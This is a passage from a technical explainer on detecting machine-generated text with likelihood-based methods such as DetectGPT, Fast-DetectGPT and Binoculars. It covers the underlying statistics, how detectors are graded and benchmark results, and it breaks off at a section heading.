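# Detecting model-generated content by testing how easily a model reconstructs it

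## How a model scores text, and how detectors are graded

Several methods for detecting machine-generated content use a generative model, a program that learns patterns from a large collection of text or images and then produces new examples. The same program can also process existing material. A language model can compute how probable an essay is, word by word, and an image model can try to redraw a photograph. The language model tends to assign higher probabilities, and the image model tends to redraw more accurately, when the material came from the model itself or a similar one rather than from a person. Detectors compute a score from these results and compare it with a cut-off to decide whether the material was machine-generated.

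### Tokens, surprisal and entropy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines tokens as basic units such as words, parts of words, characters and punctuation marks. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. To write, a program draws one token from that list, adds it to the text and repeats. To score an existing text, the program computes the same list at each position and looks up the probability of the token the author used.

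Take the sentence "The kettle began to whistle", count each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives these (made-up) probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| kettle | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| began | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| to | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| whistle | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The product of the five numbers, 1 in 262,144, is the probability of the whole sentence. Such products soon become too small to handle, so detectors work with logarithms. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability of the word that came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, one for each halving of the probability. The sentence has 18 bits in all, or 3.6 per word. This average is the log-perplexity, and Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, write it for a text of $L$ tokens as

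$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to this power, here $2^{3.6}$, or about 12. On average, each word in the sentence is as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely words.

Entropy is the average surprisal of all the candidates for the next word, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, so it doesn't depend on which word actually came next. Suppose that after "The kettle began to" the model gives "boil" a probability of 1/2 and "whistle" 1/4, and spreads the remaining 1/4 evenly over 1,024 other words, so that each has a probability of 1/4,096 and a surprisal of 12 bits. The entropy is then $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 12 = 4$ bits. "Whistle" has a surprisal of 2 bits, which is below the entropy. If the author had written "sulk", one of the 1,024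 other words, its surprisal would have been 8 bits above the entropy, and the log-perplexity of the sentence would have risen from 3.6 to 5.6.

A cruder measure is rank, the actual word's position when the candidates are listed from most to least probable. In this example, "boil" ranks first and "whistle" second. Detectors often average the logarithm of the rank, because a few very unlikely words would otherwise dominate the average.

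### What the detectors have in common

Content that a model can easily predict or restore probably came from that model or one like it, partly because a model writes by drawing words from its own probabilities. High-probability words therefore turn up often in its output, while a human writer doesn't use those probabilities. Hans and colleagues add that training lowers log-perplexity, so a model is likely to score its own output as unsurprising. The assumption is still standard, and *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test set for Chinese text, describes detectors that need no training in these terms.

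Text from a model unlike the scoring model can have higher perplexity than human text. For *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million generated texts, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) computed average perplexities under GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Human texts averaged 21.2, GPT-2's own texts 8.1 and GPT-4's 13.4, but texts from MPT-30B, an open model from a different developer, averaged 66.9. Half of the MPT texts were generated with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words already used and so produces odder text, but so were half of the GPT-2 texts. A detector that flagged low perplexity under GPT-2 XL would have passed much of MPT's output as human.

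Detectors measure ease of prediction in three main ways. The simplest is likelihood, which means computing the text's log-perplexity and flagging the text if it is low. Probability curvature compares the text's probability with that of slightly rewritten versions. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *DetectGPT* that minor rewrites of a model's text tend to lower its probability under that model, whereas rewrites of human text may lower or raise it. In the kettle example, replacing "boil" with any other word makes the ending less probable, while replacing "whistle" may make it less or more probable.

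Reconstruction error is how much a model's reconstruction of an item differs from the original. To measure it, the detector gives the model a damaged, compressed or otherwise altered version of the item and has the model restore or redraw it. A small error counts as evidence that the item came from the model. This method doesn't need word probabilities, so it suits images, since many image generators don't readily provide probabilities.

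### The best possible test

Each of these scores stands in for something better. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, write the ideal score for a text $x$ as a ratio,

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x)}{P_{\text{human}}(x)},$$

the probability that the model would produce the text, divided by its probability among human writers. (They prove that the same ratio is the ideal test of whether a text was in the model's training data.)

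Among all tests with a given rate of false accusations, the one that flags the texts with the highest ratio misses the fewest machine texts. *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) established this result, now known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Here the hypothesis being tested is "a human wrote this". A false accusation means rejecting that hypothesis when it is true, and a missed machine text means accepting it when it is false.

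The proof compares the ideal rule, which flags every text whose ratio is at least some cut-off $c$, with a rival that has the same rate of false accusations but flags a different set of texts. Flagging a text adds its human probability to the rate of false accusations and its model probability to the rate of detection. Because the two rules have equal rates of false accusations, the texts that only the ideal rule flags have the same total human probability, $h$, as the texts that only the rival flags. The texts that only the ideal rule flags have a total model probability of at least $ch$, because each has a ratio of $c$ or more, while those that only the rival flags have less than $ch$. The rival therefore detects less machine text at the same rate of false accusations.

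Likelihood alone can separate human from model text much less well than the likelihood ratio does. Imagine a language with two words, A and B, a model that picks each with probability one half, and human writers who pick A nine times out of ten. Every ten-word text has the same probability under the model, 1 in 1,024, so a likelihood threshold cannot distinguish human text from model text. The ratio of the model's probability to the human probability can, because it is about 165 for a text with five As and five Bs and about 1/40 for a text with nine As and one B. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) uses a similar toy language to show that detectors built on log probabilities can perform poorly in simple cases, no matter how much human and machine writing differ.

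The numerator of the likelihood ratio can be computed with any language model, but nobody has a formula for the denominator, the probability of the passage among human writers. Counting does not help, since most passages of a few hundred words have occurred once or never. Koike and colleagues sort the workarounds into two kinds. Some detectors replace the human distribution with an outside reference, such as a second language model or a file-compression program. Others use the average probability of altered versions of the text under the model. DetectGPT does this, and its method depends on the assumption that rewording shifts a text's probability more under the model than among human writers. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) takes a third approach, comparing the text with one sample of human writing and one of machine writing.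 Its score equals a log-likelihood ratio exactly, but only within a simplified model where each symbol in a sequence depends on the one before it.

The numerator is also uncertain. The lemma assumes that both distributions are fully specified, but Zhou and colleagues point out that in practice neither is, because the user rarely knows which model to suspect. They treat the machine distribution as a mixture of many models. Neyman and Pearson had already shown that with several possible alternatives, the best test against one is not necessarily the best against another, so there may be no single best detector for all models.

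### The first detectors

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, built a tool to help people detect generated text. Their premise was that text generators draw too heavily on the limited part of the language where the model is confident. For each word, the tool computes the probability, the rank and the entropy of the prediction, then colours the word by rank: green for the model's top 10 candidates, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Human text has more red and purple than machine text, which is mostly green and yellow.

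They tried the measures on 50 articles from each of six sources. The three machine sources were GPT-2 at two settings and the *Washington Post*'s system for automatic sports and election reports. The human sources were children's books, the *New York Times* and scientific abstracts. They graded each measure by its AUROC, the chance that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text. Average word probability under the small version of GPT-2 reached 0.71, plus or minus 0.25, so it must have worked well on some combinations of sources and hardly at all on others. The share of words in each colour band reached 0.87 and varied less. Simple word counts reached 0.63.

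In a trial with 35 students, accuracy at telling real articles from fake ones rose from 54% without the colours to 72% with them. The gain is probably real, but the low starting point makes it look more impressive. Three in five of the texts were fake, so a student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 60%. The students also had a short tutorial between the two rounds, which may explain some of the improvement.

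OpenAI tested a simpler version, a threshold on the total probability of a text, in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). When the largest GPT-2 model scored GPT-2 output, the threshold was between 83% and 85% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The generator drew only from its 40 most likely words at each step, which should have made detection easy. A basic classifier that counted words and word pairs did better, with 93% accuracy on the largest model's output. When OpenAI trained the generator further on Amazon reviews but left the scoring model unchanged, the threshold's accuracy fell to 76%.

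A threshold on the average log-probability per token became the standard baseline for later work, but it works less well on newer models. *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) had each of seven models score its own continuations of human texts alongside the originals. On news articles, the AUROC was 0.89 for GPT-2 XL and 0.57 for Llama-13B, a stronger model that Meta released in 2023. On Wikipedia paragraphs, it fell from 0.91 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing, because Llama gave the human paragraph the higher probability more often than not. The drop was smaller on short fiction, from 0.97 to 0.84.

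This is partly due to the sampling method. The figures come from text sampled directly from the model's probabilities. When Su and colleagues restricted four of the models to the most likely words that together cover 96% of the probability, the average AUROC on news rose from about 0.79 to 0.87, as the GLTR premise would predict. Entropy has usually been weaker. Mitchell and colleagues found that its average AUROC was 0.57 on news and on Wikipedia text, and 0.38 on stories, where the signal was reversed. Llama-13B was an exception. In Su and colleagues' tests, entropy reached about 0.69 on its news articles and 0.70 on its Wikipedia paragraphs, well above the log-probability threshold's scores.

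### Classifiers, watermarks and access to the model

A detector that applies a threshold to likelihood, rank or curvature is called zero-shot because it needs no training on labelled human and machine examples. A trained classifier, such as OpenAI's word-counting baseline, learns from such examples whatever features separate the two sets. It can be very accurate on text similar to its training data; OpenAI's 2019 report describes one that identified GPT-2 text with about 95% accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues object that such classifiers tend to overfit to the topics in their training data and need retraining for each new source model. The two types can overlap, since a classifier can take surprisal or rank as an input.

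With watermarking, the developer builds a faint statistical pattern into the model's word choices as it writes, and a checker later looks for the pattern. Zhou and colleagues note that the checker needs to know the secret function or random numbers behind it, so watermarks are of little use to an outsider whose suspect model has none. Zero-shot scores are appealing largely because they need no cooperation from the developer when the text is generated. *SPADE* (2026) still uses two of them, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, as baselines for new detectors.

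These scores require a scoring model, which assigns the probabilities. The source model is the one that wrote the text, if a model did. In a white-box setting, the detector can score the text with the source model itself. In a black-box setting, it has to use a different model and rely on the two being similar. For white-box access, Mitchell and colleagues require only that the source model return log probabilities, not that its internal parameters be visible. Su and colleagues use "black-box" differently, for a detector that has access only to a model's output, which in their account mostly describes trained classifiers.

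### Error rates

A detector gives each text a score, and a text counts as machine-written if its score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Evaluators usually fix the false positive rate first. Dugan and colleagues adjusted each detector's threshold until it flagged 5% of their human texts, then measured how much machine text it caught. ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, could not get its false positive rate below 16.9% at any threshold. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) also sets its threshold on a separate sample of human texts, on the grounds that in cases such as academic misconduct, avoiding false accusations matters more than balancing the two kinds of error.

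AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. An area of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the area to radiologists as the chance that a random diseased patient ranks as more suspicious than a random healthy one. Their example paired each of 51 abnormal brain scans with each of 58 normal ones, making 2,958 pairs. The scan reader's ratings put the abnormal scan higher in 89% of the pairs, counting ties as half, so the area was 0.89.

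A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at low false positive rates. Suppose detector A gives 5% of human texts a higher score than any machine text, and ranks everything else correctly. Detector B scores 90% of machine texts above every human text, and scores the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1%, A catches no machine texts and B catches 90% of them. Hans and colleagues found that the AUROC of real detectors was often uncorrelated with their true positive rate when the false positive rate was below 1%. They report results at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, the lowest rate they had the computing resources to measure reliably.

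A false positive rate also depends on the texts used to measure it. Hans and colleagues cite 2023 work by Liang and others in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English test as model-generated.

Even an accurate and stable rate does not give the chance that a particular flag is wrong. That depends on the base rate, the share of machine text in the pile to begin with. Consider a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and run it over a million documents:

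| | 5% machine-written | 0.1% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 45,000 | 900 |
| Human texts | 950,000 | 999,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,500 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 17% | 92% |

The detector is the same in both columns. A flag from it multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by 90, the ratio of its two rates. Odds of 1 to 19 become 90 to 19, which is fairly strong evidence. Odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999, so the author is still probably human. Neyman and Pearson stated this limit explicitly. They offered their tests as rules for keeping errors infrequent in the long run, and denied that such a rule could show whether the hypothesis was true in a particular case.

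In the second column, raising the true positive rate to 100% would still leave 91% of flags wrong. Keeping the true positive rate at 90% and cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 wrong flags and 900 correct ones, so 10% of flags would be wrong.

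## DetectGPT: comparing a passage with slight rewrites of it

A likelihood threshold applies the same cut-off to every passage, although some subjects are easier to predict than others. A routine match report written by a person may well be more probable than an experimental poem written by a model. DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues released in January 2023, compares the likelihood of each passage with that of slightly altered copies. The copies share the passage's subject, style and length, so those features affect the likelihood of the passage and its copies about equally.

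In Stanford HAI's *Human Writer or AI?* (2023), Mitchell traces the idea behind DetectGPT to the small, arbitrary biases that even strong models have towards one phrasing over another. A model's own text already follows those biases, so slight rewrites tend to lower its probability more than they lower the probability of human text.

### The procedure

DetectGPT needs a scoring model, ideally the source model, and a second model to write the alterations. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues used T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text. The detector then works as follows:

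1. Pick two-word spans at random and hide them until 15% of the words are hidden. In a 200-word passage, that means 15 spans.
2. Have T5 fill the gaps, which produces one rewrite.
3. Repeat with new random spans until there are enough rewrites, typically 100.
4. Compute the log probability of the original and of every rewrite under the scoring model.
5. Subtract the rewrites' average from the original's log probability.
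6. Divide by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities, and flag the passage if the result is above a threshold.

The fifth step estimates what Mitchell and colleagues call the perturbation discrepancy,

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right],$$

where $p$ is the scoring model's probability and $q(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of rewrites that T5 produces from $x$. (The Neighborhood attack, a test of whether a text was in a model's training data, uses an identical calculation.) The division in the last step corrects for passages whose rewrites vary a lot, since these can show a large difference by chance. It raised the AUROC by about 0.02.

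Here is the calculation for two made-up passages of equal length, with four rewrites each:

| | Human passage | Model passage |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the original | −120 | −150 |
| Log probabilities of the rewrites | −117, −119, −123, −125 | −154, −156, −157, −161 |
| Average of the rewrites | −121 | −157 |
| Perturbation discrepancy | 1 | 7 |
| Standard deviation of the rewrites | 3.7 | 2.9 |
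| Final score | 0.3 | 2.4 |

A likelihood threshold would rank these the wrong way round, because the human passage is the more probable one. DetectGPT ranks them correctly.

In *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rewrite the sentence "Joe Biden recently made a move to the White House." They list GPT-2's log probabilities for the original, −3.69, and for eleven of the rewrites, which average −3.44. The discrepancy is therefore −0.25, or about −0.7 when divided by the standard deviation. Ten of the eleven rewrites are more probable than the original, so DetectGPT would not attribute the sentence to GPT-2.

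### Why the score resembles curvature

We can picture log probability as height in a landscape where similar passages lie close together. A passage on a hilltop is higher than the average of its neighbours. On an even slope, the uphill and downhill neighbours cancel out, so the passage is as high as their average. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize that model text tends to sit on hilltops and human text does not.

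The mathematical version treats a passage as a point $x$ in a space of many dimensions, and a rewrite as $x+z$, where $z$ is a random step. It assumes that the log probability $f$ is smooth. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $x$. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total curvature along all the axes, and is negative at a peak of $f$.

Hutchinson's trace estimator finds the trace without computing the whole matrix. If the components of $z$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

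$$\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top H z\right] = \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] = \sum_i H_{ii} = \mathrm{tr}(H),$$

because $\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. A finite difference then approximates $z^\top H z$, the curvature in the direction of $z$, from three heights:

$$z^\top H z \approx f(x+z) + f(x-z) - 2f(x).$$

(The general formula takes a step of $hz$ and divides by $h^2$. Mitchell and colleagues set $h$ to 1.) Now average over many steps. If $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely, $f(x+z)$ and $f(x-z)$ have the same average, so

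$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(x+z)\right] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The left-hand side has the same form as the perturbation discrepancy. A large positive value indicates strong negative curvature, which means the passage is near a local peak.

For actual text, this is only an analogy. Nothing lies halfway between "boil" and "whistle", so log probability has no derivatives with respect to the words. Mitchell and colleagues get around this by treating T5 as if it took a small step in a continuous space of meanings and then put the result into words, though they don't construct such a space.

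The symmetry assumption is also doubtful. If T5 replaces "whistle" with "boil", there is no opposite replacement to balance it. A gap-filling model also tends to choose common words, so it will replace an odd word with a likely one more often than the reverse. The score therefore reflects the slope around a passage as well as the curvature. This probably helps detection, since human writers use more odd words and rewrites of their passages gain more probability.

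DetectGPT uses T5 to fill the gaps in each rewrite so that the result is still a plausible passage. Random substitutions would lower the probability of nearly any text, whether a person or a model wrote it. When Mitchell and colleagues filled the gaps with random words from the vocabulary, detection was poor.

### The 2023 results

Mitchell and colleagues took human-written BBC news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories from a Reddit writing forum. They gave the first 30 tokens of each text to a model and had it write a continuation. The five models ranged from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. Each model scored its own output.

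DetectGPT had the best AUROC of the zero-shot detectors in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and model. The exception was GPT-NeoX's stories, where average log-rank did slightly better. On GPT-NeoX's news articles, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot detector. Stanford HAI reported this result as identifying authorship correctly 95% of the time, but that describes accuracy, which is a different measure from AUROC.

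The team also tested DetectGPT on news, stories and answers to biomedical questions generated by two much larger commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2. DetectGPT averaged 0.83, about the same as the larger of OpenAI's trained classifiers (0.82) and well above a log-probability threshold (0.69). On GPT-3 text, the classifier scored higher than DetectGPT on news (0.92 against 0.84) but lower on biomedical answers (0.71 against 0.84). This fits the complaint that classifiers learn the topics in their training data.

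The AUROC rose with the number of rewrites up to about 100, then levelled off. To test partly edited text, Mitchell and colleagues had T5 replace random five-word spans in machine-written news. The AUROC stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. This is encouraging but limited evidence about human editing, because a model wrote the replacements too. Stanford HAI more cautiously describes detection as fairly good when edits changed fewer than 10–15% of the words.

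### Scoring with a different model

All of these figures assume that the detector can score text with the source model. To see how much this matters, Mitchell and colleagues had three models score each other's output. The AUROCs below are averages over the news, Wikipedia and story datasets:

| Source model | Scored by GPT-J | Scored by GPT-Neo | Scored by GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
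| GPT-Neo | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The average is 0.96 when a model scores text it generated and 0.76 when it scores another model's text. GPT-J, the largest of the three, was the worst at scoring the others' text, so a larger scoring model isn't necessarily a better substitute for the model that generated the text. Miao and colleagues repeated the test with fewer rewrites and again found that detection worked best when a model scored its own text.

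The penalty for scoring a passage with a model other than the one that wrote it can be much larger. Ong and Quek (2024), in *Applying Ensemble Methods to Model-Agnostic Machine-Generated Text Detection*, ran DetectGPT with small models on news articles. When a small GPT-Neo model scored its own articles, the AUROC rounded to 1, but when GPT-2 Medium scored the same articles, it was 0.25, far worse than guessing.

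With the wrong scoring model, the rewrites can make detection worse. In tests reported in *AGENT-X* (2025), DetectGPT with GPT-Neo as the scoring model averaged 0.82 on ChatGPT text and 0.62 on GPT-4 text, while plain likelihood under the same model reached 0.94 and 0.82. This may be because the peaks are specific to each model, while many models share a general tendency towards predictable words. A text could then be easy for GPT-Neo to predict without being near one of GPT-Neo's peaks.

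### Cost and the quality of the rewrites

Judging one passage with 100 rewrites takes 100 rounds of gap-filling and 101 scoring runs. Miao and colleagues call this prohibitive for commercial models, where each run may be a paid query. Fast-DetectGPT, a successor that avoids separate rewrites, is about 340 times faster.

More queries don't always make DetectGPT accurate, even when the source model is available. Miao and colleagues tested it on text from LLaMA2-7B, an open Meta model, using LLaMA2-7B itself to score passages and T5-large to rewrite them. With 200 queries per passage, the AUROC was 0.71 on news, but close to guessing on Wikipedia text (0.53) and stories (0.46). On text from Vicuna-7B, a relative of LLaMA2 trained on conversations, the same set-up scored 0.95, 0.88 and 0.94, respectively.

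Their own method scores only a few of the rewrites with the source model. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to those scores and uses similarity between rewrites to estimate the rest. At each step it queries the rewrite whose score is most uncertain. With four queries, it reached 0.87, 0.80 and 0.90 on the LLaMA2-7B texts. If the method only estimated DetectGPT's average with fewer queries, it should not beat the 200-query version by so much. Miao and colleagues observe that the rewrites it selects tend to have much lower probabilities than random ones, so the improvement may come from comparing the passage with less probable rewrites.

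The size of the rewriting model matters more than the number of rewrites. Su and colleagues found that DetectGPT's AUROC, averaged over six source models and three datasets, was 0.87 with ten rewrites from T5-3B and 0.85 with 100 rewrites from the smaller T5-large. A likely explanation is that clumsy rewrites lower the probability of human and machine text alike, leaving less difference to measure.

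Su and colleagues proposed a variant that is less sensitive to this. Normalized perturbed log-rank, or NPR, replaces log probability with the average logarithm of each token's rank, and replaces subtraction with division:

$$\mathrm{NPR}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log r(\tilde{x}_i)}{\log r(x)}.$$

Here $\log r$ is the average log-rank of a text and $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_n$ are the rewrites. If the original averages 0.8 and its rewrites average 1.2, the NPR is 1.5. Rewriting pushes words further down the model's list of candidates in machine text than in human text, so a high ratio suggests that a machine wrote the original.

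NPR beat DetectGPT in 20 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a small margin. NPR averaged 0.94 on news, 0.87 on Wikipedia text and 0.97 on stories, against 0.93, 0.85 and 0.95 for DetectGPT. On Wikipedia text and stories, NPR was as accurate with about ten rewrites as DetectGPT was with about 100. Switching from T5-3B to T5-large lowered NPR's score by 0.04 on average and DetectGPT's by 0.08.

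However, NPR barely improved on DetectGPT in the hardest case, Wikipedia-style text from Llama-13B, where DetectGPT scored 0.47 and NPR 0.49. Su and colleagues also tested a score that needs no rewrites, a text's average log probability divided by its average log-rank, with the sign reversed. It reached 0.69 on the same text and averaged 0.89 on Wikipedia-style text across all seven models, better than either rewriting method.

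### Shuffling the text

Two methods from 2026 still compare a passage with an altered version of it, but without the gap-filling model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) shuffles the sentences within each paragraph and leaves the paragraphs in order. If the text is a single sentence, it shuffles the words. GPT-Neo then computes the perplexity of the original and the shuffled version, so each passage needs two scoring runs instead of 101.

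The detector computes up to five features from the two perplexities: their sum, difference, ratio, log-ratio and percentage change. If shuffling raises the perplexity from 10 to 14, for example, the sum is 24, the difference is 4 and the ratio is 1.4. For each feature, the detector checks whether the value is more typical of human or machine text in the passage's domain, such as news or recipes. It then classifies the passage by majority vote.

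La Cava and Tagarelli argue that shuffling disrupts machine text more because models write one token at a time without a global plan, whereas human writing varies more in how one sentence leads to the next. Their measurements show a larger effect on machine text but don't establish the cause. The sum also partly reflects ordinary perplexity, so some of the accuracy may not come from shuffling.

On RAID, the large benchmark from Dugan and colleagues, the average error rates over eight domains were:

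| Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Luminol-AIDetect | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.7% | 4.4% |

Luminol-AIDetect wrongly flagged human text least often but missed more machine text than Binoculars, including 15% of machine-written scientific abstracts. Its advantage was greater on altered text. When an attacker swapped letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, it missed 0.6% of machine texts, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed 98%. It missed 32% when the attacker replaced words with synonyms. On machine-written news in 18 languages, it missed 9% on average, compared with 82% for Binoculars and 58% for Fast-DetectGPT.

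The method needs labelled human and machine texts from each domain to learn what values are typical, so it is closer to a very small trained classifier than to a zero-shot method, as La Cava and Tagarelli describe it. It seems to transfer well between source models, since they fitted the RAID version on GPT-3 text and tested it on text from 11 generators.

### Shortening the context

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, leave the passage intact and change how much of it the scoring model can use. To calculate their score, context perturbation discrepancy, they compute each token's probability twice, once given all the preceding text and once given only the token immediately before it. The gain in log probability from the full context measures how much the earlier text helped predict that token.

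A large gain isn't suspicious in itself, because some contexts make almost any sensible continuation easier to predict. The method therefore subtracts the gain that the scoring model would expect at that position. With $p_t$ for the full-context probabilities and $q_t$ for the one-token ones, the deviation for the actual token $x_t$ is

$$\delta_t = \log\frac{p_t(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)} - \sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}.$$

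The sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. To score a passage, the detector adds up the deviations and divides by the standard deviation their total would have if the scoring model had chosen each token. A high score suggests that a machine wrote the passage.

In the kettle example, the full context "The kettle began to" gives "boil" a probability of 1/2, "whistle" 1/4 and each of 1,024 other words 1/4,096. Suppose that after "to" alone, "boil" has a probability of 1/256, "whistle" has 1/1,024 and the other words share the rest equally. The full context then raises the log-probability of "boil" by 7 bits and "whistle" by 8, and lowers that of any other word by about 2. The expected gain is $\tfrac12\cdot7+\tfrac14\cdot8-\tfrac14\cdot2=5$ bits. Subtracting it from each word's gain gives scores of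 +3 for "whistle", +2 for "boil" and about −7 for "sulk", one of the other words.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on three recent collections of English text, using the open model Falcon-7B to compute the probabilities. The method's average AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the next-best detector and 0.69 for both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 80% of machine texts, while the best other detector caught 47%. On one of the collections, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did slightly worse than guessing, while the method's AUROC was 0.94.

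Most of this performance depends on subtracting the expected gain. Without that step, the AUROC on the three collections fell to between 0.58 and 0.66. Using only the previous token as the short context worked better than using the last two, four or eight. Scoring a text took 0.18 seconds on average, compared with 0.23 for Fast-DetectGPT and about 0.12 for simple likelihood.

The method's accuracy still depends on the scoring model. When Tang and colleagues replaced Falcon-7B with the version trained to follow instructions, the AUROC on one collection fell from 0.94 to 0.80, mainly because human texts scored higher. The method also caught only 37% of the texts from one source model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at a 5% false positive rate. A threshold set to flag 5% of human writing in English flagged 12% of human writing in Spanish. Deleting characters from the machine texts in one collection cut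 the share the method caught from 66% to 21%.

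## Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars: comparing each word with the words a model expected

The next word is much easier to predict at some points in a sentence than at others. A surprisal of 6 bits is therefore high where the scoring model's expected surprisal is 2 bits, but ordinary where it is 7. Fast-DetectGPT (2023) and Binoculars (2024) correct for this by comparing a text's surprisal with a model's expected surprisal at each position. Fast-DetectGPT uses the difference between the two, and Binoculars uses their ratio.

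### Fast-DetectGPT: a difference

DetectGPT is slow because changing one word changes the context for every later word, so the scoring model has to process each rewrite separately. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by leaving the passage unchanged and drawing alternative words for each position based only on the original text before it. The scoring model needs to process the passage only once, because the probabilities it produces at each position include those of every alternative.

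Let $\tilde{x}$ be a string of such alternatives, one for each position in the passage $x$. The string need not make sense as a text. Its conditional probability is

$$p(\tilde{x}\mid x)=\prod_j p(\tilde{x}_j\mid x_{<j}),$$

where $x_{<j}$ is the original text before position $j$. The detector's score is

$$d(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}},$$

where $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\log p(\tilde{x}\mid x)$ over many strings. This has the same form as DetectGPT's final score, with single-word alternatives in place of T5's rewrites. A sampling model $q$ supplies the alternatives. It can be the scoring model itself or a different one.

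By default, the program draws 10,000 strings, but it doesn't have to draw any. The alternatives at different positions are independent, so the mean and variance of the total are sums over positions:

$$\tilde{\mu}=\sum_j \tilde{\mu}_j,\qquad \tilde{\mu}_j=\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<j})\log p(v\mid x_{<j}),$$

$$\tilde{\sigma}^2=\sum_j\left(\sum_v q(v\mid x_{<j})\log^2 p(v\mid x_{<j})-\tilde{\mu}_j^2\right).$$

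Here $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Bao and colleagues found that this closed-form solution was about 10% faster than drawing samples and had almost the same accuracy. When one model does both the sampling and the scoring, $-\tilde{\mu}_j$ is the entropy at position $j$, so the numerator of the score is the passage's total entropy minus its total surprisal.

Bao and colleagues call the score conditional probability curvature and describe machine text as having positive curvature. In DetectGPT, Mitchell and colleagues describe machine text as having negative curvature, as a peak does in calculus. Both descriptions mean that machine text is more probable than its alternatives.

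### Binoculars: a ratio

Hans and colleagues divide the log-perplexity of a text by its log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another model. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two models' probabilities and $L$ for the number of tokens, the Binoculars score is

$$B(x)=\frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \log p_1(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i\sum_v p_1(v\mid x_{<i})\log p_2(v\mid x_{<i})}.$$

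A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The score's denominator is the surprisal under the second model, averaged over the first model's predictions. (This follows Hans and colleagues' formula; their explanation in words swaps the two models.) The two models must share a vocabulary, and the main tests used Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions.

If the two models were identical, the denominator would be the average entropy. With two different models, it equals the first model's entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, so it allows for ordinary disagreement between language models. The method relies on the two models being closer to each other than either is to a human writer. Hans and colleagues found that it works best when the two perform about equally well.

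### One position worked through

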